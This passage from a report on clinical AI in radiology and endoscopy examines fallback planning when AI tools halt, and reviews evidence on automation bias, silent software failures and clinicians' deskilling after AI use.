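Sometimes another AI product takes over, and little work returns to people. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, stopped using a commercial tool for improving clinical documentation because of security and privacy concerns, and built its own. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that hospitals have also dropped tools because Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had made them redundant. A replacement spares staff most of the disruption but gives them no practice at working without AI. They also still need a fallback mode if the old product stops before the new one is ready.

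### When the whole imaging system goes down

A failure of the PACS is usually much worse than a halt of the AI. *Being fully digital*, an account from a Dutch academic pathology laboratory, reports that when the laboratory's computers fail, pathologists can go back to their microscopes and stain samples by hand, usually with little disruption. When a radiology department's systems fail, its staff usually can't make any diagnoses at all. A radiologist who has lost only the AI is more like the pathologist, because they can still read the images.

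In April 2026, Ellen Sun, a radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, advised emergency radiologists on planning for these failures. As AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports, she warned that radiologists who work after hours are more likely to encounter downtime, because planned maintenance and upgrades can go wrong, and are more vulnerable to it, because fewer colleagues are around to help. She also cited a 2015 study in which about 30% of unplanned radiology IT failures lasted 12 hours or more. Failures of that length outlast a night shift, so the radiologist who sets up the fallback mode may have to hand it over to someone who has never used it.

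Sun divided the response to a disaster into four phases:

- In mitigation and prevention, the department studies its weak points and its earlier failures. Old scanners, insecure software and radiologists' home workstations are among the usual ones.
- Planning and preparedness means giving each person a role, choosing reliable ways to communicate and working out the staffing for each site.
- During the response, staff receive structured messages with instructions, perhaps through Microsoft Teams or WhatsApp. They keep a central log of the scans, who read each one, any critical findings and the time that someone told the referring doctor.
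- Recovery includes a meeting to discuss what went well and what to change.

Sun also recommended regular drills. Her advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how much patients suffer when imaging systems fail. She mentioned delayed care and permanent loss of patient data as risks. She also cited more than 500 compromises in US healthcare in 2025, but a scanner can keep working after a database is stolen, so that figure is a poor guide to how often radiologists lose their images.

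Measurements of the harm are harder to find than advice. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019) noted in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* a lack of reports on how such breakdowns affect emergency departments. They studied three Swedish departments that went without their electronic records for 96 hours, 48 of them because of an unexpected breakdown. They asked all staff to rate their workload from 1 to 6 before, during and after the downtime. They also collected the number of patients in the department, their length of stay and the number admitted to hospital from the fallback system.

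The same design would work well for an AI halt and would be easier to carry out, because the RIS keeps recording when radiographers take scans and radiologists report them. A department could collect workload ratings during the halt and compare them with the waiting times. The London survey came two months after the withdrawal, so respondents had to rely partly on memory.

### What carries over to an AI halt

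Much of the emergency advice applies whether a department has lost the PACS or only the AI. In both cases it needs named people, a separate way to send messages and enough cover at night. Sun's central log would also be useful, but after an AI halt it needs an extra column to record whether the software had already analysed the scan.

Notifying staff matters more when an AI system is halted than when the PACS fails, because the screen may look almost the same without the AI. Everyone notices a PACS failure within minutes because nobody can open an image.

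The number of patients may also differ. A hospital that can't view any scans may send ambulances elsewhere or cancel appointments. A hospital that has lost only its triage AI will probably keep accepting patients at the usual rate, since its scanners and radiologists are still working. People who planned for a cyberattack may therefore have counted on a drop in demand that doesn't happen.

Harm is also harder to detect after the loss of triage AI than after a PACS failure. A PACS failure delays almost everybody, so the average time to a report rises sharply. Without triage AI, the average can stay the same while urgent patients wait longer, so the department should check report times separately for patients whose scans turned out to show something urgent.

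The biggest difference between a PACS failure and an AI halt is in the people who take over. After a PACS failure, the department has the same radiologists as the day before, and they read scans as they always have once the images are back. After an AI halt, radiologists can see the images straight away, but the hospital may have reduced its staff or redesigned its clinics around the software, which could start the failure cascades that worried Macrae's interviewees. The radiologists may also have changed how they search an image. A downtime plan that only restores access to images does not address either problem.

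## How does over-reliance on AI weaken the fallback?

After a year of working with AI, a radiologist may read scans less carefully or be less able to read them alone. The first problem is *over-reliance*, which means accepting the AI's output, or the absence of a flag, without adequate checking while the AI is in use. The second is *deskilling*, a loss of unaided ability that persists when the AI is absent. To tell them apart, a department could switch off the software, tell the radiologist it is off, and test how well they read that afternoon. If they read as well as they did before they used AI, the problem was over-reliance.

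Over-reliance on AI weakens the fallback even though the fallback begins only when the AI stops. Radiologists who rarely question the software are slow to notice when it fails silently, so more patients' scans go through the faulty system before anyone halts it. During an outage, radiologists who are used to flags may also assume an unflagged scan is normal when the software never analysed it.

### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

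The underlying habit is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on pilots. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow makes what psychologists call an error of commission. Missing a cancer because the software did not mark it is an error of omission. Brady and colleagues also describe the opposite habit, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's output.

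The best-known measurement dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

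| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't apply directly in a hospital. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the researchers simulated the AI. They also compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, rather than readings with and without AI, so the table can't show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.

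In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it wrongly marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six.

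More surprisingly, the false marks raised specificity from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer healthy women with the marks on the screen than without them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case in which six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI, but only two did when shown three AI marks. The marks had suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, and readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

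The reading order could also explain both results, because everyone read without AI first and with it second. If readers had become more reluctant to mark anything by the second round, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity risen. A control group that read twice without AI would have helped to separate the effect of AI from that of reading order.

The readers' eye movements changed only slightly. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation in a 25-second reading. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked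 it.

Other studies find less bias, at least among experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. False alarms from the software reduced the share of readings that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. The experienced readers in the mammography experiment also resisted the false marks but still missed the unmarked cancers, so experience may protect people better against a wrong alert than against a missing one.

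*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives more reason for optimism. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. The second readers' job was to judge the case again, which may have made them more sceptical than radiologists who use AI as an aid.

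Evidence that radiologists disagree with AI can also mislead. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counts 86 instances in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the software, and they were right in 76. But that count leaves out every instance in which most of them accepted a wrong answer from the software. In a survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But people can sincerely believe they don't defer to the AI and still be swayed by it, especially if they see its answer before forming their own impression.

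Time pressure makes over-reliance worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that participants moved their estimates towards the AI's whether or not the AI was accurate, and moved them further under time pressure. Staff on a busy night shift may therefore be the least likely to notice that the software has gone wrong.

### How over-reliance hides a fault

A department often discovers a silent failure because its radiologists keep disagreeing with the software. Over-reliance reduces the number of disagreements. It also distorts any audit that treats the radiologist's report as the truth, as the Royal College of Radiologists' method largely does. Such an audit measures

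apparent sensitivity = cancers the AI flagged ÷ (cancers the AI flagged + cancers only the radiologist found)

Suppose 100 patients have cancer, a fault lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 70%, and radiologists accept every correct flag. Based on the mammography experiment, radiologists might catch 71% of the cancers the software misses if they read as if they were alone, but 39% if they lean on the software.

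| | Before the fault | After the fault | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Apparent sensitivity if radiologists catch 71% of misses | 93% | 77% | 16 points |
| Apparent sensitivity if radiologists catch 39% of misses | 96% | 86% | 10 points |

Over-reliance hides about half of the fall in the software's performance after the fault, and makes the software look better than it is even before the fault. It also delays the investigation if the department waits for a fixed number of disagreements between readers and the software. A fault that independent readers would have exposed in a week takes over-reliant readers almost 13 days to expose, and the look-back review must then include every patient scanned in the extra days.

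These figures are rough. A broken tool might start to miss cancers so obvious that even a trusting radiologist would see them, and the department would then catch the fault sooner. The experiments also measured individual decisions, not how long a department takes to notice a fault. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, expects that even experienced radiologists who are used to good AI might overlook a change after a software update. This is an expert's opinion, but the arithmetic suggests why it could happen.

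Clauser recommends regularly testing the software on a separate set of images representative of the hospital's own patients. If the department already knows the right answers for those images, the test can reveal a fall in the software's sensitivity no matter how much the radiologists rely on the AI.

Staff may also not know which faults to look for. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients from short case descriptions, sometimes with help from a deliberately biased AI. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients.

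Software that writes text can make a wrong answer look well supported. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on clinical questions, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with a language model. When physicians had been right and the model's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Supporting citations also made physicians more likely to accept correct advice, so removing them would have a drawback. But a faulty drafting tool that still produces convincing references could stay in use for a long time.

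### When a missing flag looks like a normal result

Hall advises radiologists never to treat the absence of a prompt as a negative result in itself. Doing so is more dangerous during an outage, because scans the software has not analysed are much more likely to show disease than scans it has cleared.

Taib and colleagues didn't simulate an outage, but the 14 cancers that the software missed created a situation much like one. The readers believed that the software had analysed the image, and the cancer was unmarked. In an unannounced outage, the same would be true for every patient with cancer. The average harm per patient would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because many of the cancers that the software would normally have marked are easier to see, but far more patients would be exposed.

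Some radiologists already arrange their work around the AI's results. In a German screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the worklist showed which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read all of these in one run, then switched to a different viewing program for the rest. They did this because sharing annotations at consensus meetings was easier if everyone had used the same program. A radiologist used to reading a "normal" list quickly could keep up that pace when the AI is halted and the tags disappear.

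AI can also change where people look. In an eye-tracking study led by Jessie Gommers, radiologists using AI spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They also detected cancer more accurately, so this was a good use of their attention while the software worked. During an outage, they would have to go back to searching the whole breast. The effect varies by tool. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers took longer when the software's marks were on the screen.

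A clear "did not run" message should remove most of the false reassurance, provided radiologists see it before they read the scan. Between the start of an outage and its announcement, they may sign reports believing that the AI has checked the images. Someone should list the scans reported in that gap without an AI result and arrange a second look. For a busy department with a 20-minute gap, that might be three or four scans.

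### Does reading first help?

The usual remedy is to have radiologists read the scan and record an opinion before they see the AI's result. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers at once, while the other eight gave provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

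Those who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% in the read-first group. The difference was larger when the AI flagged a finding, which they reported 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the read-first group. On findings where radiologists usually agree, they were more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall, they were slightly more accurate (91% against 90%) and rated the AI as more useful. Both groups spent a similar amount of time on each image.

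Reading first seems to have worked mainly by reducing the AI's influence. After seeing the AI's results, the read-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so by rarely changing their answers they avoided some of its mistakes but also lost much of its help. For findings that needed urgent care, reading first made little difference to how often readers followed the AI's flags.

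A newer experiment using images from human patients is less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own rating first, they still changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The difference of four readings is too small to show that rating first protects radiologists from wrong advice.

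The Milan radiologists changed their minds much more readily than the veterinary ones. One guess is that moving a rating by one category takes little effort and feels like a small concession, whereas the veterinary radiologists would have had to reopen a completed list of 33 findings. The Milan study was also small, half of its mammograms showed cancer, and its AI was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use should be.

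In a third round, the Milan radiologists also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which areas of the image most influenced the AI. They followed wrong advice about half as often as before, in 17.8% of AI-first readings and 17.2% of read-first ones. Everyone used the heatmaps last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Radiologists can check a heatmap against the image immediately, which may be why heatmaps helped people resist bad advice while citations made them more likely to accept it. But Pesapane himself warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

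A language model's answer can also change when the clinician answers first. Everett, Bunning and Chen tested 70 clinicians on diagnosis in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with the usual reference sources. When the clinician went first, the AI often repeated what the clinician had written, despite instructions to reason independently. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A repeated opinion is little use as a check, so the AI should produce its own answer before it receives the clinician's.

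Reading a scan before seeing the software's marks may also take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pools studies of software that finds lung nodules on CT, estimates that reading first added 77.5 seconds per scan, while showing the marks from the start saved 11.4 seconds. Either result could be due to chance. If the first estimate is right, the extra time comes to about 65 minutes over 50 scans, which is a lot for a department that bought the software to save time.

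Accuracy alone is a weak reason for radiologists to read images before seeing the AI's result, but the practice is more useful as preparation for a halt. If they record their first opinion, an audit can compare it with the AI's result even if they later defer to the AI. That should move the department from the bottom row of the sensitivity table towards the middle one. Radiologists also keep searching whole images, and they are more likely to notice an outage because the result they expect after their own reading doesn't arrive.

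A department could get part of this benefit by hiding the AI's result until after the first reading in a random tenth of cases. At 50 scans a day, this would add six to seven minutes. The audit would take longer to find a fault than if radiologists read every scan first, but the AI's influence would distort the comparison much less.

### Can people watch an algorithm?

Some hospital leaders doubt that people can reliably monitor AI under any arrangement. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, told a conference that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there aren't enough people to do it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said that keeping a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every instance,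 since physicians won't check every summary and citation.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* acknowledges that oversight can easily fail, and that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. It recommends assigning the work deliberately and dividing it among several people. The radiologist corrects errors in individual cases as they arise, others look for drift across many cases over days or weeks, and a compliance officer can require changes. In its example of software that detects bleeding on head CTs, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer monitors the AI's performance. Both need time set aside for this work and a way to communicate with front-line staff.

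The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Adusumalli's objection is strongest against a plan that relies on a tired radiologist to spot a fault one scan at a time, and the evidence on missed cancers supports him. A safety officer who reviews a weekly chart doesn't need the same unbroken attention. But the framework is still a proposal, and it doesn't address his point about staff numbers. In a hospital with one radiologist on call, that person may also be the senior auditor on other days.

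The framework also counts *handover*, in which people take over when the AI fails, as a form of oversight. People can take over only once they know the AI has failed, so a department that depends on vigilance alone may begin its fallback mode late. After that, radiologists read scans themselves instead of watching an algorithm for rare mistakes, and poor vigilance over software doesn't mean that they will read scans badly.

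## Do clinicians perform worse without AI after working with it?

Over-reliance should stop once radiologists know that the AI is off, but deskilling would remain. Most of the direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor, the *endoscopist*, passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for cancer and for polyps, small growths that sometimes turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether each mark is right.

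### How a skill could fade

The simplest explanation is lack of practice. A radiologist who has let software measure every lung nodule for three years may have become slower and less consistent at measuring by hand. This loss should build up over months or years, and clinicians would need practice to reverse it.

Clinicians may also rely on the software to do part of the looking for them. If it usually marks the polyp, an endoscopist may stop scanning the whole screen. Psychologists call this *cognitive offloading*. The endoscopist is still able to search the whole screen but is less in the habit of doing so. The habit of relying on the software could form within weeks and might disappear as quickly.

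Trainees face a different problem because they may never learn the skill. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, call this *upskilling inhibition*. A trainee whose results look good with AI may never have been competent without it.

These explanations call for different plans. If experienced staff have only lost the habit of searching, a department needs extra checks for the first days or weeks of a halt. If they are out of practice, they need retraining. If trainees never learned to read alone, a senior colleague has to cover for them until they can.

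### What a study has to compare

Comparing doctors with and without AI in the same month measures what the software adds. To detect deskilling, researchers have to compare the *unaided* performance of the same doctors before and after they worked with AI, on similar patients. Ideally, they would also follow doctors who never used it:

effect of AI exposure = change in users' unaided performance − change in non-users' performance

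The three main colonoscopy studies, from Poland, Japan and Norway, had no comparison group of doctors who didn't use AI, so they can't show how much of any fall in unaided detection was due to something else, such as a change in the patients. For example, if unaided detection fell from 30% to 26% among doctors who use AI and from 30% to 28% among doctors who don't, something other than AI use would explain two of the four points.

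The usual measure in colonoscopy is the *adenoma detection rate*. An adenoma is a type of polyp that can become cancer.

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies with at least one adenoma found ÷ all colonoscopies

Patients of endoscopists with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate counts patients with at least one detected adenoma, so an endoscopist who finds one of a patient's five adenomas scores the same as one who finds all five. The rate also depends heavily on who the patients are, and nobody knows how many of them had adenomas that the endoscopist missed.

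### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres joined a trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

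Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on the days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found an adenoma in about 39 more of those patients. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma (the probability of finding one divided by the probability of not finding one) were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

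The missing adenomas were probably not the most dangerous ones. The endoscopists found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for the study to rule out a drop in detection, but these figures show no sign of one.

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. Almost half of the diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period were still done without AI, and people with decades of experience don't forget in three months how to find a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while AI was running. If they are right, the study measured a change of habit, and it can't show whether that habit would last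 after the AI was permanently removed.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The unaided patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, though they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. The detection rate was 14.8% in the younger group and 35.6% in the older, so shifts of age within each group could still have affected the results.

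Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, that the researchers had no record of *withdrawal time*, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Without it, nobody can tell whether the endoscopists searched less well or hurried.

Even with AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Their own searching may have got worse, with the software making up only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the unaided group had been using it too. But the detection rate would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas. A comparison group of endoscopists without AI would have shown which explanation was right.

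The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. By this arithmetic, the five women account for about two-thirds of the 39 missing patients. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, so a likelier explanation is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this explanation for the two centres whose rates started highest and fell furthest.

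### No decline in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched patients on their characteristics, which left 2,356 examined with AI and 2,356 without. They called endoscopists "high detectors" if their adenoma detection rate had been at least 25% before the centre introduced AI, and "low detectors" otherwise.

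They tracked performance with a *cumulative sum*, a running score that shows a trend sooner than yearly averages do. In a simple version with an expected rate of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the score, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients ends at zero, and one who finds them in 20 ends at −5. A score that keeps falling suggests a loss of skill.

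In the rooms without AI, the high detectors maintained a higher detection rate and the low detectors showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of such software does not deskill endoscopists. It also cautions that the study covered a single centre and no beginners, and that its team included developers of the AI. Over three years, endoscopists could also have improved for other reasons, such as experience or better equipment, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

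The editorial explains the contrast with Poland partly by saying that the fall there was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. This is wrong because the Polish study had no inexperienced endoscopists.

### No clear change in Norway

The Norwegian study is the only one of the three in which the AI was removed completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Six were experienced and had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

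The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than at least one adenoma. The endoscopist judges a polyp's size by eye against an instrument, so there is no need to wait for a laboratory result.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
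| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither odds ratio shows a significant change, but the interval for the experienced group includes a possible loss. Before AI, this group's detection rate was 28.3%, which is equivalent to odds of 0.395. Multiplying those odds by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives 0.300, or a detection rate of about 23%. The study therefore can't rule out a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. It makes a large loss less likely but doesn't refute the Polish result.

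Most of the less experienced group's apparent lasting gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, comes from a change in who was doing the colonoscopies. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures after the AI was removed, and they had found polyps less often from the start (24.7% between them, against 37.5% for the other four). The four who carried on at a normal pace went from 37.5% to 38.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 takes account of this change, but not of differences in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences would raise the detection rate and could hide a small decline in performance.

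The trainees' results are also hard to interpret because their colonoscopies after the AI was removed took place on average 17 months later than those before it was introduced. If trainees would normally have improved in that time, an unchanged detection rate could mean that the AI had held them back. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after their first 300 colonoscopies, so these trainees may have had little room to improve.

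### Why the studies disagree

Case mix and timing explain some of the difference. In Poland, a change in the waiting list could have lowered detection over six months. The Japanese and Norwegian studies lasted long enough for general improvement to have raised it. These biases run in opposite directions, so the true effect may lie between the headline results. A fall of two or three points would fit both the Polish and Norwegian figures, and might be hard to see in the Japanese running scores.

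The choice of measure also matters. A 3 mm adenoma counts toward the Polish rate, but a polyp of that size doesn't count toward the Norwegian one. In one of the colonoscopy trials reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI mainly improved detection of adenomas smaller than 10 mm. If AI mainly helps clinicians find small growths, those are probably the ones they would miss without it, and the Norwegian researchers would have overlooked part of that loss.

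Pedersen and colleagues give more weight to how the AI was used. The Polish endoscopists kept switching between days with AI and days without it, so habits from one could carry over to the other, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo co-wrote both papers, so this explanation doesn't come from a rival group.

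The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the results from Japan, where endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI and their unaided detection did not decline. Either alternating isn't enough to cause a decline, or the long follow-up in Japan hid one.

Reliance on the software may have differed too. In Norway, AI made no clear difference to experienced endoscopists even while it was on. If they took little notice of it, removing it would have had little effect. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 13 Canadian endoscopists, found a similar pattern. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert, those in mid-career used the software as a safety net, and most of those late in their careers stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them. But the Polish endoscopists had decades of experience,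 so if reliance explains the difference, they should have been among the least affected. This is another reason to suspect that something other than AI contributed to the fall.

The colonoscopy studies justify concern but don't establish a reliable figure for planning. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly treats the Polish result as evidence from a single before-and-after study that can't show how large or lasting the effect is.

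### Radiology has one small study of stopping

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a halt in radiology. Three senior radiologists had reported 980 chest CTs before ever using AI for such scans. They then worked with nodule-detection software for about 26 months. For the study, they stopped using the software and each reread their own old scans without AI. They read the scans again after three more months without it.

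| Reading of the same 980 scans | Scans with at least one nodule reported |
|---|---|
| Original report, before any AI | 370 (37.8%) |
| After stopping 26 months of AI use | 260 (26.5%) |
| After three months without AI | 423 (43.2%) |

Because the scans were the same each time, a change in patients can't explain the drop, as it might in the Polish study. The size of the drop is worrying. If a department reads 500 chest CTs during a two-week halt, a fall from 37.8% to 26.5% would mean about 57 fewer scans with a reported nodule. However, most of the difference came from nodules of 5 mm or less, and many nodules that small are harmless.

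Nobody checked which of the reported nodules were real. The radiologists may have missed nodules on the second reading, or they may have reported fewer false ones. After two years of working with software that marked tiny spots, they might also have decided that many weren't worth reporting.

The conditions of the readings also differed. The original reports were for real patients, and the radiologists had more than the images to go on. The rereadings were for research, using the images alone, with no patient waiting for the result. That could explain why the radiologists found fewer nodules on the second reading, but not why they found more on the third, which took place under the same conditions. The third reading also produced more nodules than the original one, so the rise can't be simply a return to normal. By then the radiologists had seen every scan twice and may have guessed what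 the researchers were looking for. The study had three readers and no comparison group, so it gives reason to test the idea properly but is a poor basis for predicting how many nodules another department would miss.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), eight radiology residents scored the severity of lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays, first without AI, then with AI on request, and then with its score always on display. AI reduced their errors and raised the agreement between them by 22%. When AI was optional, they asked for it in 70% of cases. The researchers defined resistance to deskilling as the ability to overcome the AI's errors while using it, which is a test of over-reliance. Measuring deskilling would have required the residents to score more X-rays without AI afterwards.

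The colonoscopy evidence on trainees is slightly more direct and is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the later independent work of six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without. They concluded that training with AI improved the quality of those colonoscopies. With only six people, however, one or two talented trainees in the AI group could produce that result.

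These studies lend little support to Shelmerdine's remark that some London trainees could no longer report confidently without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment from outside medicine, fits the remark better. The result makes it more believable that using AI can weaken people's unaided work, but it isn't evidence of how well a radiologist would read a scan.

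### What would happen in the first days of a halt?

In a sudden halt, staff lose an AI they use every day, with no time to prepare. The Norwegian design looks most like this because the AI was removed and didn't return. But the endoscopists knew in advance that they would lose it, and the results pool all their colonoscopies afterwards. For the experienced group, the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with AI. If they had a bad first week and then recovered, the pooled figure would barely show it.

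The Polish AI-free days are in one way a better model of a short outage. Each came soon after a day with AI, and the endoscopists could see that the software was off. They also knew it would be back, which may have made it easier to put in less effort. Wu and colleagues tested people after they had stopped using AI, but the three radiologists each had to reread an average of about 327 scans, which probably took much longer than a few days.

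No published study appears to look separately at the first days without AI, and splitting up the existing data wouldn't help much. If the researchers in Norway took the first 20 unaided colonoscopies from each of the six experienced endoscopists, they would have only 120 procedures. With a detection rate of 28%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, so a fall as large as the Polish one could go unnoticed.

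Wu and colleagues describe a possible "vulnerability window" when AI goes down. Until someone measures it, a department could treat the first two weeks of an unplanned halt as a period of higher risk. For example, it could ask a second radiologist to reread a sample of the types of scan for which the AI had been most useful. Rereading adds work when the halt has already made staff busier, so the sample has to be small and well chosen.

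### Can practice without AI protect skills?

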